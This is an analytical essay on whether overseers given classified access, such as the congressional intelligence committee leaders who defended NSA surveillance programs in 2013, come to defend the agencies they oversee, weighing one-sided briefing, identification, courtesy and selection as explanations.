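# Whether overseers given confidential access come to defend what they oversee

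## Overseers who are let in on secrets, and their defence of NSA surveillance in 2013

An overseer is a person or body that checks another institution on behalf of the public or a legislature. Many overseers can work from public material, but others need access to secrets. Legislators on intelligence committees hear classified briefings about spy agencies, bank examiners read confidential loan files, and government testers evaluate unreleased AI models. These overseers usually promise not to disclose what they learn, and they learn much of it from the institution they oversee.

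One objection to giving overseers confidential access is that it changes them, so that they end up defending the institution they oversee. The events of 2013 in Washington are a useful test of this because much of what the overseers said and did is on the public record. That June, newspapers published secret documents from the National Security Agency (NSA), which intercepts communications for the US government. The congressional intelligence committees had received briefings on the programs in those documents for years, and their leaders immediately defended the programs.

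### Being read in

When American officials "read in" a person to a secret program, they approve the person for access, brief them on what the program does, and have them formally acknowledge the briefing, usually by signing a nondisclosure agreement.

According to the Congressional Research Service's *Protection of Classified Information by Congress* (2026), every member of the House must swear an oath in each two-year Congress not to disclose classified information except as the House or its rules allow. Senators take no such oath, but their staff must sign a nondisclosure agreement to get a security clearance. Staff of the Senate's intelligence committee also agree under oath to obey the Senate's rules.

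Most of the classified information that Congress holds comes from the executive branch, and the agency that originates a document decides how highly to classify it. Members also have little expert help. According to the Congressional Research Service, current rules allow a House member no more than two cleared aides, and neither may hold the extra clearance for "sensitive compartmented information", which covers many of the most closely guarded programs. A member who sits on no relevant committee may therefore have to judge such a program without an aide cleared to read about it. The intelligence committees have their own cleared staff, which is one reason the rest of Congress relies on those committees.

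### The intelligence committees and the two NSA programs

Congress created its intelligence committees because an earlier, more trusting arrangement with the agencies had broken down. *Rediscovering Congressional Intelligence Oversight* (Langston, 2015) uses the political scientist Loch Johnson's term "Era of Trust" for that arrangement, which lasted from 1947 to 1974. It ended when the reporter Seymour Hersh disclosed in the *New York Times* that the Central Intelligence Agency had run operations inside the United States. In 1975 the Senate opened an inquiry chaired by Senator Frank Church of Idaho, and the House opened one led for most of its duration by Representative Otis Pike of New York. Church's committee held public hearings on the agencies' misdeeds, and the reforms that followed included permanent intelligence committees in the Senate in 1976 and the House in 1977. These committees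 were meant to keep a small group of legislators informed of the agencies' secret activities, so that Congress would not have to rely on the press to learn of abuses.

In 2013 Dianne Feinstein, a California Democrat, chaired the Senate intelligence committee, with Saxby Chambliss, a Georgia Republican, as vice chairman. Mike Rogers, a Michigan Republican, chaired the House intelligence committee. Dutch Ruppersberger, a Maryland Democrat, was its ranking member, the senior member from the minority party.

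The leaks concerned two programs that people confused at the time and still confuse today. Erwin and Liu (2013) compared them for Congress in *NSA Surveillance Leaks*, a month after the first news stories.

The *phone-records program* collected records of Americans' calls in bulk. For each call, the NSA received the calling and receiving numbers, the date and the duration. It did not receive the conversation, the subscriber's name or the caller's location beyond the area code. The government relied on Section 215 of the USA Patriot Act, which lets the FBI ask the Foreign Intelligence Surveillance Court, which sits in secret, to order a company to hand over "any tangible thing" relevant to an authorised investigation. The FBI applied on the NSA's behalf. The order that the *Guardian* published on 5 June covered Verizon customers and extended the program, which had already run for seven years,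 by three months. The NSA had to destroy the records within five years. Critics doubted that a whole population's call records could be "relevant" to an investigation in the sense the law intended.

The *Section 702 program* collected the content of communications, such as emails, from foreigners abroad whose messages passed through American networks. It is named after a section that Congress added in 2008 to the Foreign Intelligence Surveillance Act (FISA), the 1978 law on spying inside the United States. PRISM, the name used in headlines, was an internal government computer system for handling this material. The NSA could not deliberately target anyone it knew to be in the United States, but it could collect Americans' messages incidentally when they wrote to a foreign target. Erwin and Liu wrote that the Section 702 program chose its targets more selectively than the phone records program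 but collected a broader range of information. They also noted that the administration did not always distinguish between the two when it argued for the value of "these programs", while some critics accepted the value of the Section 702 program and doubted only that of the phone records program. Much of what the committee leaders said also failed to distinguish between them.

### Deference, identification and capture

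Several words for what can go wrong with an overseer tend to run together in this debate.

*Deference* means accepting or defending the overseen body's position more readily than the evidence warrants. For example, a committee member defers if an agency tells her that a program has stopped ten attacks and she repeats the figure in public without asking about any of them. Even if the figure later turns out to be right, she did not have good grounds for relying on it when she repeated it. A colleague who went through the ten files and then defended the program just as warmly would not have deferred.

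*Identification* means that overseers come to see themselves as sharing the membership, aims or reputation of the body they oversee. A bank examiner who has spent years in one bank's offices and starts to say "we" when she means the bank has identified with it, though she may still write a harsh report.

*Capture* occurs when an overseer's work steadily shifts toward the interests of those it oversees, for whatever reason. If an inspectorate's staff hope for jobs in the industry and their reports grow more lenient year after year, the industry has captured the inspectorate, whether or not any inspector likes the companies. One lenient report would not be enough to show capture.

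The claim that confidential access makes overseers more favourable to the body they oversee does not depend on a theory of their motives. It does require evidence that their position changed, which a forceful defence on television does not provide by itself. To test the claim, one needs to know where overseers stood before they had access, or where comparable people without access stand, and then look for a shift toward the institution. An overseer who backed the program all along has not shifted, and one who turns against it after learning its secrets is a counterexample. Even a shift toward the institution may be a reasonable response to new evidence rather than deference.

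### June 2013

Feinstein and Chambliss answered the *Guardian* within a day, in the Senate Intelligence Committee's *Feinstein, Chambliss Statement on NSA Phone Records Program* (6 June 2013). They said that the law allowed the government to collect data about calls but not to listen to them. They wrote that the executive branch had briefed the intelligence and judiciary committees of both chambers extensively, and that every member of Congress could have seen detailed information before each vote to renew the law. In their view, no warrant was necessary because the courts had found no reasonable expectation of privacy in such records. They credited "FISA authorities" in general with identifying terrorists and the people they talked to, but named no case and attributed no success to the phone records alone. They concluded that "these lawful intelligence activities must continue" under the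 oversight of all three branches of government.

They were blunter at an impromptu news conference in the Capitol the same day. Feinstein told reporters that the purpose of such work was to ferret out plots before they happened, and added, "It's called protecting America", which Talking Points Memo used as its headline. Chambliss called the program "nothing particularly new", since it had run for seven years and every senator had been told of it. He also went further than the written statement, saying that the program itself had "proved meritorious" because it had gathered significant information on "bad guys" and only on them.

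On 9 June, Feinstein and Rogers appeared on the ABC programme *This Week*. According to ABC News' *Intelligence Committee Leaders Defend NSA Surveillance*, Feinstein said that the phone-records program was walled off within the NSA and that few people could reach the data. She said that the records held what appears on a telephone bill, and that anyone who wanted the content of an American's calls needed a court order. Rogers said that the NSA was not listening to Americans' calls or reading their emails.

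Feinstein and Rogers now both cited the cases of Najibullah Zazi, arrested in 2009 for plotting to bomb the New York subway, and David Headley, an American who had scouted targets for the 2008 attacks in Mumbai. Rogers was more definite, saying of the Zazi case that "it's exactly the program that was used". He called the program the key piece in stopping the attack, a claim that others soon disputed. Feinstein spoke of flying past the site of the World Trade Center and thinking of the people who had jumped from the towers. She said that she was open to public hearings, but that nearly all the instances in which the programs had disrupted plots were classified, and "that's what's so hard about this."

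The Washington Times (2013) reported that she also said the published court order had come with a second document, then still secret, which set out the restrictions on the program. Few people outside the government could have made that correction that weekend. Deputy Attorney General James Cole publicly confirmed it nine days later.

Neither Rogers nor Feinstein had any sympathy for the source of the leak. PBS NewsHour's *Lawmakers Debate Leaks As National Security Whistleblower Reveals His Identity* (2013) records Rogers saying that the leaker had violated an oath and released just enough about a sensitive program to be dangerous. "I absolutely think they should be prosecuted," he said. Asked if she agreed, Feinstein said, "I do." The public did not yet know who the leaker was. Edward Snowden, an NSA contractor, identified himself in the *Guardian* later that day. Rogers also dismissed Glenn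 Greenwald, the journalist who had reported the story, saying he "doesn't have a clue how this thing works".

A week later, on 16 June, Rogers repeated his assurance about phone calls and emails on CNN. In the excerpt published as *Rep. Rogers to Crowley*, he predicted that Americans would come to a different conclusion once they could see how many plots the government had stopped.

His committee tried to show them on 18 June at an open hearing, which was rare for the panel, titled "How Disclosed NSA Programs Protect Americans, and Why Disclosure Aids Our Adversaries". All five witnesses came from the executive branch, including General Keith Alexander, the NSA's director.

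In the House Intelligence Committee transcript *House Select Intelligence Committee Holds Hearing on Disclosure of National Security Agency* (2013), Rogers opened by thanking the NSA's staff and complained that they kept hearing public allegations of nefarious activity, "all of them wrong". He praised Alexander as a patriot for agreeing to extend his service. He told the public that the committee had received extensive and regular briefings, mostly in closed session, and that the collection was legal, court-approved and subject to extensive oversight. He said with some frustration that members sworn to protect secrets could not correct the falsehoods in circulation, because the facts needed to correct them were also classified. At such times, he added, "our enemies within become almost as damaging as our enemies on the outside". Before Alexander testified, Rogers told him that he had struck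 the right balance between protecting sources and keeping the public's trust.

Ruppersberger agreed with nearly all of it. "NSA is in my district," he said, and he reported that the people who worked there were worried that the public thought they were doing something wrong, which was "not the case at all". He said the purpose of the hearing was to set the record straight. Congress had approved and reauthorised both authorities within the past two years, he said, and they had been instrumental in helping to prevent "dozens of terrorist attacks", many of them on American soil. He ended by insisting again that the NSA could not listen to Americans' calls or read their emails without a court order.

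Alexander then said that the two programs, "together with other intelligence", had helped to prevent potential terrorist events more than fifty times since 2001. He promised to bring the committee classified documents on every case the next day. So Ruppersberger had vouched for the dozens of cases before the committee received those documents, though he may well have heard about some of the cases in earlier briefings.

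Cole described the safeguards to the hearing. An analyst could search the phone records only from a number for which a specially trained official had found, in writing, "reasonable, articulable suspicion" of a link to a terrorist organisation, a lower standard than a criminal search warrant requires. The court had to renew its order every 90 days and received a report every 30 days. When somebody made a mistake, the Justice Department reported it to the court and to the intelligence and judiciary committees, so in his account the reports that reached Congress came from the executive branch.

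### The autumn, and Feinstein's bill

By September Feinstein accepted that the law should change, and she set out her plans at an open hearing of her committee on the 26th. The Washington Times (2013) reported that she still considered the program fundamentally constitutional and legal. She thought the public had "a misperception" that somebody needed to correct, and she left it to the administration to persuade Americans that the program was useful.

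In October Feinstein broke with the NSA on another matter, after newspapers reported that it was spying on the leaders of allied countries and had collected the communications of the German chancellor, Angela Merkel, since 2002. In the Office of Sen. Feinstein's *Feinstein Statement on Intelligence Collection of Foreign Leaders* (28 October 2013), she declared herself "totally opposed" to such collection unless the country was at war with the United States or there was an emergency. She complained that her committee "was not satisfactorily informed" about certain activities that had gone on for more than a decade, and announced a major review of all intelligence collection. She treated the phone-records program separately in the same statement, describing it as something the NSA did "under a court order". She was willing to attack the agency in public, but she distinguished a program on which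 her committee had been briefed from activities that she thought officials had kept from it.

The next day the committee began to amend her bill, the FISA Improvements Act, and on 31 October it approved the result by 11 votes to 4. The Senate Intelligence Committee (2013) announced the vote under a headline about greater privacy protection, oversight and transparency. The first provision it listed was a prohibition on the bulk collection of communication records, "except under specific procedures and restrictions set forth in the bill". The exception mattered more than the prohibition because it allowed bulk collection to continue. The committee's *Report to Accompany S. 1631, the FISA Improvements Act* (2013) explains that bulk collection "remains authorized" so long as the court imposes a list of conditions. Most of those conditions were already in force, as Cole, Erwin and Liu's description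 from that summer shows.

| Feature of the phone-records program | Practice in mid-2013 | Under Feinstein's bill |
|---|---|---|
| Bulk collection | Allowed, by court orders lasting 90 days | Allowed, by court orders lasting at most 90 days |
| Content of calls | Not collected | Collection barred by statute |
| Grounds for a search | Reasonable, articulable suspicion | The same, with a written record of each finding sent to the court, which could reject it |
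| How long records last | Five years | Five years, with the attorney general's approval for searches of records older than three |
| Public information | Program secret until the leak | Yearly figures on searches and the investigations they led to |

The bill would have added some real checks on surveillance. It would have made unauthorised access to data acquired under FISA a crime punishable by up to ten years in prison, and let the surveillance court appoint outside experts to advise it on novel questions of law. It would also have given the Senate the power to confirm the NSA's director and inspector general, and Congress a yearly report on violations of law by the intelligence agencies. Another provision would have expanded the government's powers by letting it continue collecting for 72 hours after a foreign target travelled into the United States, while it sought emergency authority.

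The Senate Intelligence Committee also published each member's votes on the amendments, which show the two leaders' positions more exactly than their speeches do. Feinstein voted to shorten the retention of phone records to three years, an amendment that failed by 7 to 8. She and Chambliss both voted against a Republican proposal to remove the retention limits altogether. But she also voted against ending bulk collection under Section 215, a proposal only three members supported. She opposed a ban on the bulk collection of mobile-phone locations and a requirement to publish any surveillance court ruling that concerned a violation of the Constitution. Both failed by one vote, so her support would have carried either. Chambliss voted against every amendment on which the committee divided. Both leaders were in the majority on the final vote, and the four members who dissented had access to the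 same secrets.

Feinstein attached her own views to the committee's report. "This is not a surveillance program," she wrote of the phone records, because nobody was listening to calls or monitoring anyone. She wrote that the program had played a role in stopping roughly a dozen terror incidents in the United States, well below the figures from June, which combined the two programs. She argued that ending it now would "substantially increase the risk of another catastrophic attack". Her committee had considered leaving the records with the telephone companies, both before and after the leak, and each time had concluded that this would not meet the agencies' needs. It had held ten hearings and other full meetings on the subject since June, and she wrote that what she had learned in those months had "confirmed our previous understanding of these programs".

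In the body of the report, the committee went further in defending the agencies. It acknowledged that officials had broken the rules of both programs in the past, but blamed human error and technical faults, and said that in seven years it had not found one wilful violation in the phone-records program. It cited the NSA's conduct before the leak as an example of checks and balances working. It said Snowden's disclosures had done "grievous harm", but conceded that many of the bill's reforms had become possible only because the programs were now public.

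The Washington Times (2013) pointed out that this was the first time any part of Congress had officially approved the bulk collection of phone records. The earlier votes that the leaders had cited in June had renewed Section 215, which covers business records in general. LegiScan's *US SB1631* (2013), a legislative tracking entry, lists the bill as having died in the Senate, with the filing of the committee's report on 12 November as its last action.

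There are three main explanations for why the leaders spoke and voted as they did. The first is that access changed them. For years they had heard about the programs mostly through one-sided briefing, meaning information that comes only from the body that runs a program, and they could not discuss it with outsiders who might have argued back. The second is selection, meaning that the leaders already favoured such programs before they received access, or stakes, meaning that they had their own interest in the programs' good name, for example because they had approved them earlier. The third is that the leaders defended the programs because they knew more than their critics did, and what they knew supported the defence.

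## The view that access turns overseers into defenders

When Congress set up its intelligence committees in the 1970s, its leaders worried that members would grow too close to the agencies, so they limited members' service to eight years. In *Governing in the Absence of Angels* (2003), Loch Johnson, a former staff member of both committees, compared overseers to ambassadors who take on the colouring of the country they live in. He wrote that legislators and their staff can come to "identify more with the intelligence agencies" than with their job as detached supervisors. He quoted Lee Hamilton, an Indiana Democrat who chaired the House committee in the 1980s, as saying that the agencies invite overseers to the CIA, give them a nice dinner, and "court them, seduce them."

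Mieke Eoyang, a lawyer who worked for the House committee from 2007 to 2010, worried about colleagues who had favourite programs and contractors, and about those who went on to jobs at the agencies. "It's going native, clientitis, whatever you want to call it," she told the McClatchy reporters Tim Johnson and Ben Wieder for *Spooks on the Hill* (2017).

The view is hard to dismiss because it does not require bad faith. A legislator can join an oversight committee meaning to be tough, learn a great deal, and come to respect the people who teach her. Some years later, she may find that she spends more time explaining the agency to the public than questioning it, even though she never decided to change sides.

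### Johnson, Glennon and Sagar

Johnson (2006), in *Our elected guardians have been asleep*, sorted legislators by how they treat the agencies. Ostriches ignore what is happening, as he thought the committees had done with al-Qaeda before September 2001. Cheerleaders only praise the agencies and support secret programs and budgets without question. His example was Pat Roberts, the Kansas Republican who then chaired the Senate committee. Skeptics see no value in intelligence operations. His example was Senator Daniel Patrick Moynihan of New York, who wanted to abolish the CIA. Guardians praise sound work and rein in the rest. Johnson thought they were the rarest type and named Hamilton as one. A Lawfare reviewer of Johnson's later book *Spy Watching* stressed that these are only ideal types.

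The types describe how legislators behave but don't explain why, since a cheerleader may have been one before gaining access. The one change of type that Johnson described in 2006 also counts against the access view. Barry Goldwater, the Arizona Republican who chaired the Senate committee in the early 1980s, began as an ostrich. Then William Casey, the director of central intelligence, gave the committee the impression that rumours of the CIA mining harbours in Nicaragua were false. They were true, and Goldwater, furious, watched the agency more closely from then on. In his 2003 paper Johnson had already concluded that co-optation was less of a problem than a widespread feeling, strongest among Republicans, that Congress ought to defer to the executive on national security. Legislators can feel this way without ever having read a secret document, so access need not be the cause.

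Michael Glennon argues more broadly in *National Security and Double Government* (2014) that Congress, the courts and the president keep the appearance of control over national security, while the officials who run the military, intelligence and law-enforcement agencies hold most of the real power. He calls these officials "Trumanites", after President Harry Truman. Glennon had been legal counsel to the Senate Foreign Relations Committee in the intelligence committees' earliest days, and he came away unimpressed by their oversight.

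Legislators, he argues, must have an opinion on everything from Syrian rebels to the tax on medical devices, and they cannot know as much as the officials about any one subject. They therefore assume that the officials' assessments of threats are correct. They also fear being told after an attack that it would not have happened had they voted the other way, so supporting the officials is the safe vote. The officials encourage this support by drafting bills, lobbying members one by one, and waiting outside the chamber during debates to supply arguments.

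Most of this would happen without any confidential access, because fear of blame and dependence on experts also affect members who don't have it. Glennon also declines to say whether institutions change people or attract those who already agree with them. Writing about judges, he says that both happen, and that the cause of their beliefs is "as irrelevant as it is unknowable" because the officials can rely on the judges either way. That is reasonable for his purposes, but the claim about access is a claim about the cause. *Review of Michael J. Glennon, National Security and Double Government* describes the theory as stylised and "only partly correct", and points out that presidents also have ample power over the agencies.

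A state needs secrets, but officials can use secrecy to hide wrongdoing, and the usual remedy is to let lawmakers and judges inspect the secrets on the public's behalf. In *Secrets and Leaks*, the political theorist Rahul Sagar (2013) doubted that they can do this well, because they lack the relevant information and cannot easily judge how much harm a disclosure would cause. He considered having a court or a panel of experts decide which secrets the president must share with Congress. He argued that political forces would eventually be tempted to capture such a body, and that citizens could not tell whether this had happened, because it would have to work in private and they could not study its reasons. He thought the public reaction to the surveillance court after Snowden's leaks supported his argument. According to the Claremont Review of Books, he objected similarly to a small core group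 in Congress that would know every secret, because its members would themselves come under suspicion. The reviewer for the New Statesman (2013) took the book's lesson to be that lawmakers and judges are too deferential and too easily captured, which leaves whistleblowers as the best check.

Sagar's point about secrecy is about what outsiders can find out, and it holds whether or not access changes overseers. An independent overseer who has studied the files and a captured one who has not will both say they have seen the evidence and found it reassuring. The public has reason to be suspicious of both, so its suspicion is poor evidence that either has changed.

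### Joining the people who know

People who hold this view suggest several ways access could change overseers, the most direct being identification. A legislator briefed on a secret program has sworn to keep the same secrets as the officials who briefed her. She can discuss the program with almost nobody but them, and she will share the blame if it goes wrong. On this account, she gradually comes to think of herself as one of the people who know, and an attack on the program begins to feel like an attack on her.

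Johnson describes some directors of central intelligence who made the group even smaller by whispering news of an operation to the committee's chair and telling nobody else. If the operation failed and the other members asked why they had not heard of it, the director counted on the chair for support.

If identification is at work, chairs and ranking members should defend the agencies more than ordinary committee members do, and the gap should widen the longer they serve. They should also be angrier with leakers than with officials who mislead them. One difficulty is that the agencies may not accept overseers as members. A former deputy staff director of the Senate committee, writing in the Foreign Policy Research Institute's *Intelligence Oversight in Congress*, recalled that intelligence officers deeply distrusted Congress and felt it was "not one of us". An overseer can still identify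 with people who do not accept her, but they will remind her fairly often that she is an outsider.

### Ellsberg's warning to Kissinger

Daniel Ellsberg described how insiders change whom they listen to. Ellsberg was an analyst at the RAND Corporation, a research institute that worked for the Pentagon, and he later leaked the Pentagon Papers, the Defense Department's secret history of the Vietnam War. In December 1968 he met Henry Kissinger in New York, shortly before Kissinger became President Nixon's national security adviser. Ellsberg expected Kissinger to receive fifteen or twenty clearances higher than top secret.

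In his memoir, Ellsberg says he told Kissinger how access to secret information would affect him. Kissinger would be exhilarated by all the new information, and almost at once he would feel like a fool for having written about these subjects for years without it. After about two weeks, he would forget that he had ever lacked the information and would think that everyone who still lacked it was a fool. It would take him two or three years to learn that secret reports are often wrong too.

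The damage happens in the meantime, according to the part of Ellsberg's warning reprinted in Mother Jones' *Daniel Ellsberg on the Limits of Knowledge* (2010). When an expert without clearances gives advice, the insider keeps wondering whether the expert would say the same thing if he knew what the insider knows. This is so tiring that the insider stops listening. Since he must also hide what he knows, he begins to use such conversations to control what the other person believes. Ellsberg warned that the insider could become "something like a moron", unable to learn from people with far more experience. He had seen this happen to his superiors, his colleagues and himself.

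An overseer who had changed in this way would dismiss critics before examining their arguments, whether or not she liked the agency. She would do so even when the secrets had no bearing on the argument, for example when a lawyer told her that the published text of a statute did not permit a program.

The warning rests on Ellsberg's recollection alone. *Who Will Tell the People?*, The Nation's review of the memoir, calls his understanding of his relations with others "at least open to question". Ellsberg was also describing officials who make policy, whereas overseers are supposed to seek out critics. His own life is a counterexample, because reading the early volumes of the Pentagon Papers in 1969, when they were still secret, ended his belief that the United States had ever had a right to try to win in Vietnam.

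### The secrecy heuristic

People may also rate information more highly because it is secret. *The Secrecy Heuristic* (Travers, Van Boven and Judd, 2014) reports three experiments that tested this using American foreign policy. In the first, people made recommendations about foreign political candidates and gave secret information more weight than public information. In the second, people judged documents from the State Department and from the National Security Council, the president's foreign-policy staff, and thought the information relatively better when the document was secret. In the third, people judged a National Security Council document.

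Two of the psychologists, Leaf Van Boven and Charles Judd, described the work in a New York Times piece, *Do You Wanna Know a Secret?*, at the height of the argument over the NSA. In one experiment, people read two real policy papers from 1995, which the government had since released, on whether the United States should intervene to stop a sale of fighter jets between foreign countries. Across the studies, people rated identical information as more accurate and reliable when it was labelled secret. They also thought national security decisions were wiser when based on information labelled secret.

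These experiments tested how people judge information. They did not measure loyalty to an agency or follow anyone through years of classified briefings. The direction of the effect is clear, but the experiments don't establish whether it is large enough to matter to someone who reads secrets every week. Favoring secret information is also not foolish, since it is sometimes better than what the newspapers have.

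The heuristic would also produce deference only where the agency decides which secrets the overseer sees, because secrecy should add as much credibility to a report that a program failed as to a report that it worked. If Ellsberg was right that insiders learn the limits of secret information after two or three years, the heuristic's effect should be strongest in new overseers and fade with experience, whereas identification with the agency should grow.

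Later experiments on secrecy have addressed different questions, mostly about the public, and none described here repeats the original design. *Unnamed but Reassuring* (2024) used two survey experiments to study what happens when unnamed officials reveal part of a secret. It argues that such disclosures can raise support for using force because people infer from them that the policy is succeeding. In *Why So Secretive?*, Myrick ran three survey experiments that varied only whether the government had hidden its involvement in a conflict from the American public, keeping the conflict's circumstances and outcome the same. She found some evidence that people prefer openness. So a secret label may make people think better of a document without making them approve of the secrecy.

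### Hearing only from the agency

An overseer who undergoes none of these changes can still end up defending a bad program if everything she knows about it comes from the people who run it. Suppose an agency has used a program in thirty investigations and it made a difference in three. Officials brief her on those three. Having seen only successes, she sincerely tells the public that the program works. She would need to know about the other twenty-seven cases to correct this impression. Critics might have told her to ask about them, but they do not know that the program exists.

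Mary Sturtevant, who worked on the Senate committee's staff, wrote in a 1992 article that the committee was "especially reliant on information provided by the very Community we hope to oversee." The Federation of American Scientists' *A Candid Look at the Senate Intelligence Committee* quotes the article at length. The committee had few other sources because hardly anyone with legitimate access to secret programs wanted to bring it information. About a dozen full-time budget staff across the relevant committees of both chambers reviewed programs worth billions of dollars. The agencies presented their budgets in a way that drew attention to new projects, and most continuing programs went unexamined. By 2013 the phone-records program had been a continuing program for years.

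Glennon quotes the *Washington Post*, which described the briefings that lawmakers received on that program in 2010 and 2011 as "by definition one-sided affairs". Lawmakers heard only from government officials. They had to read the documents in certain secure offices and leave their notes behind, and the rules restricted what they could discuss with colleagues, outside experts or their own staff. The surveillance court's chief judge, Reggie Walton, said that the court also had to rely on the accuracy of what the government told it and could not investigate violations itself.

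Asking questions is of limited help. Eoyang told Johnson and Wieder that questioning agency leaders was "like a game of 20 questions", because they answered only if the question was precise. They would say, for instance, that they did not do a certain thing "under that authority". A legislator who did not know about a second authority could be misled even if every answer was true.

The Iran-contra affair shows that even an overseer whose loyalties nobody doubts can accept false claims from the people he oversees. In the mid-1980s, staff of the National Security Council secretly supported rebels in Nicaragua after Congress had restricted such aid, and they funded the operation partly with proceeds from arms sales to Iran. When leaders of the intelligence committees asked about the rumours, the staff denied them. Hamilton, Johnson's model of a guardian, believed the denials, just as a cheerleader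 would have. Overseers can therefore defer to an agency without identifying with it, so repeating its claims is not enough to show that an overseer has taken its side.

An overseer's response to bad news from outside the agency can distinguish the two. One who agreed with the agency because she had heard only its side should change her mind, as Goldwater did, whereas one who has come to identify with the agency is more likely to explain the news away.

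At the same hotel meeting, Ellsberg suggested a remedy to Kissinger, which was for the White House to put the same questions about Vietnam to several agencies at once, with a deadline too short for them to agree on an answer. Kissinger did so, and the replies ran to more than five hundred pages. The military commanders and the Saigon embassy were consistently more hopeful than the CIA and the Pentagon's civilian analysts. A briefing from the military alone would have hidden that disagreement. Overseers can use this method only where more than one body knows the facts, and the NSA held nearly all the operational knowledge about the phone-records program.

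### Courtesy and daily contact

Hamilton's remark about dinners at the CIA points to a more ordinary explanation, which is that committee staff need the agencies' help every day, and people find it awkward to criticise those who help them. The former deputy staff director who wrote for the Foreign Policy Research Institute explained that the Senate committee had about thirty staff while the three largest agencies had tens of thousands of employees, and that the agencies could frustrate any inquiry through delay, concealment or deception. The staff had to earn the agencies' cooperation, which took two or three years.

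Once relations were good, the agencies benefited as well. When the press attacked the CIA, the former official wrote, the committees could act as the agency's "defender" and rebut "the latest conspiracy theory or alleged scandal" with authority. This is an insider's description of the Senate committee at what the same essay presents as its best, and it fits June 2013 closely. The word "defender" alone doesn't show that an overseer is doing her job badly, because if she knows a charge is false, she ought to rebut it. Good relations become a problem if they lead her to rebut charges that are true.

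The agencies try to get their overseers to like them. One former committee staff member told Johnson and Wieder that the agencies treated visiting staff "as royalty". Physical closeness may matter too. According to the *Washington Post*, which Glennon quotes, the surveillance court spent about thirty years in the Justice Department's main building, on the same floor as the government lawyers who argued before it.

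If contact softens overseers, those who deal with the agencies most should be the most lenient, and a quarrel should make them tougher. One of Johnson's cases fits this pattern closely. According to a senior aide, Richard Shelby, an Alabama Republican, did little in his early days on the Senate committee. Then George Tenet, the director of central intelligence, failed to invite him to the ceremony at which the CIA named its headquarters after George H. W. Bush, and Shelby took up oversight "with a vengeance".

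Other evidence fits this view less well. Johnson found that only about a third of members, on average, came to routine public hearings between 1975 and 1990, and agencies had little chance to win over those who stayed away. The eight-year limit was supposed to prevent cosy relationships, but by 2003 Johnson saw a growing consensus that it had harmed oversight, because members left just as they had learned enough to be useful. He wanted to abolish or lengthen it. People who once worked for an agency do not always side with it either. Fred Fleitz, a former CIA analyst on the House committee's staff, told Johnson and Wieder that he was "sort of appalled" when a CIA official pressed him in 2009 to go along with the agency's analysis of Iran's nuclear program.

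### The committee leaders of 2013

One-sided briefing fits the events of 2013 best, especially Ruppersberger's readiness to vouch for dozens of prevented attacks before the files arrived. Ellsberg's warning fits Rogers's dismissal of Greenwald and his confidence that the secret cases would win the public over. But Rogers's position had some basis, since his critics did lack facts that he had. A refusal to engage with the legal objection would be a stronger sign of what Ellsberg described, because anyone could assess that objection by reading Section 215. The leaders mostly answered it by saying that courts and Congress had approved the program.

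Rogers also used the language of identification when he praised the NSA's staff and spoke of "enemies within". This is weaker evidence than it looks, because a politician who had always admired the agency would have said the same. Identification also explains Feinstein's behavior poorly. In July 2013 the *New York Times*, which Glennon quotes, reported that the Senate committee had concluded in a classified report that the CIA misled the White House, the Justice Department and the congressional committees about how well its harsh interrogations worked. Feinstein chaired that committee and fought the CIA long and bitterly over the subject. She was accusing the CIA of exaggerating its successes in the same months that she repeated the NSA's account of its own.

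General loyalty to the intelligence agencies cannot explain that, though loyalty to one program might. A difference in her sources might also explain it. The committee had compiled its own report on the interrogations but, as far as the public record shows, it learned about the phone records mainly from hearings and briefings. Her anger in October over the spying on allied leaders fits the same pattern.

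None of these mechanisms can be as strong as the phrase "going native" suggests, because four senators with the same access voted against her bill in committee. At most, access makes deference more likely, and something else must explain which overseers defer. One possible explanation is that the leaders had a stake in the program because they had approved it.

### Whether the account fits any outcome

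Critics can fairly object that people apply this explanation after the event and can make it fit any outcome. They can say that a committee chair who defends an agency has come to identify with it, and that one who attacks it is a rare guardian or has been offended by the agency. Glennon comes close to saying this outright. After listing cases in which courts ruled against the national security officials, he concludes that "enough apparent counterexamples exist to preserve the façade." On that reading, a court ruling confirms the theory whether it goes for or against the government.

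The objection succeeds against the general claim that access changes people. It is weaker against the specific mechanisms, because evidence could show each of them to be wrong. If one-sided briefing explains a chair's support for a program, her support should weaken after she has seen the agency's failures. If identification explains it, her support should have grown over her years on the committee.

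Johnson's cases give some idea of how such a test might come out, and they favour one-sided briefing as the explanation. Goldwater grew tougher after Casey misled him. Edward Boland, the House committee's first chair, often tried to stifle aggressive oversight until junior members pushed him and he too clashed with Casey over Nicaragua. Bob Graham, a Florida Democrat who led the Senate committee in 2002, hardened when the administration stonewalled his inquiry into the September 2001 attacks. Porter Goss, the Florida Republican who chaired the House committee, went from critic to advocate when a president of his own party took office. He had access throughout, so access cannot explain the timing.

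These are a few well-known chairs, however, and their conversions were easy to notice because each followed a public quarrel or a change of president. Johnson would have had no such moment to record for an overseer who softened a little every year.

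## The view that the defenders were chosen or had stakes of their own

On this view, most of the 2013 defenders had never been tough overseers, though they may have looked exactly like overseers who had softened a little every year. Party leaders had appointed legislators who already supported the agencies, or whose voters and donors did, and years of briefings changed little. Those who had approved the phone-records program also had their own reputations to protect once it became public.

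This account is easier to check than a claim about loyalty, because appointments, careers, donations and votes leave public records. But it is harder to find out what overseers thought about a secret program before they were told about it.

### How members reach the committees

The Speaker of the House appoints the members of its intelligence committee, as the Congressional Record's *Appointment of Members to House Permanent Select Committee on Intelligence* (2001) shows, but in practice each party's leader picks that party's members. Inside Defense reported that John Boehner, the incoming Speaker, had chosen eleven Republicans to sit under Rogers, six of them new to the committee. Nancy Pelosi, the Democratic leader, named the Democrats in January 2011. In her office's release, *Pelosi Announces Democratic Members of the House Select Committee on Intelligence* (2011), she said that protecting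 Americans depended on "providing our intelligence professionals with the tools and support to do their jobs". She did not mention oversight there, though Ruppersberger did.

Senate leaders have less freedom to choose members. According to The Washington Times' *Senate Intelligence Committee*, eight of the committee's fifteen seats go to members of the Appropriations, Armed Services, Foreign Relations and Judiciary committees, with one from each party on each committee.

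Members also decide whether they want the work, and most have little reason to. Amy Zegart, in *The Roots of Weak Congressional Intelligence Oversight*, quotes former CIA director Michael Hayden as saying that nobody gets a bridge built or a road paved by serving on an intelligence committee. People who volunteer anyway probably care more than most about national security, but they don't necessarily approve of what the agencies do. Russ Feingold, a Wisconsin Democrat, cast the Senate's only vote against the Patriot Act in 2001 and later joined the intelligence committee. *Secrecy and Negligence*, William Bendix and Paul Quirk's 2015 study of how Congress handled the surveillance programs, quotes him telling the Senate in 2010 that the government had misused Section 215 of the act, and adding, "I cannot elaborate". He was a skeptic when he joined and remained one after years of access, as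 one would expect if overseers mostly keep the views they bring.

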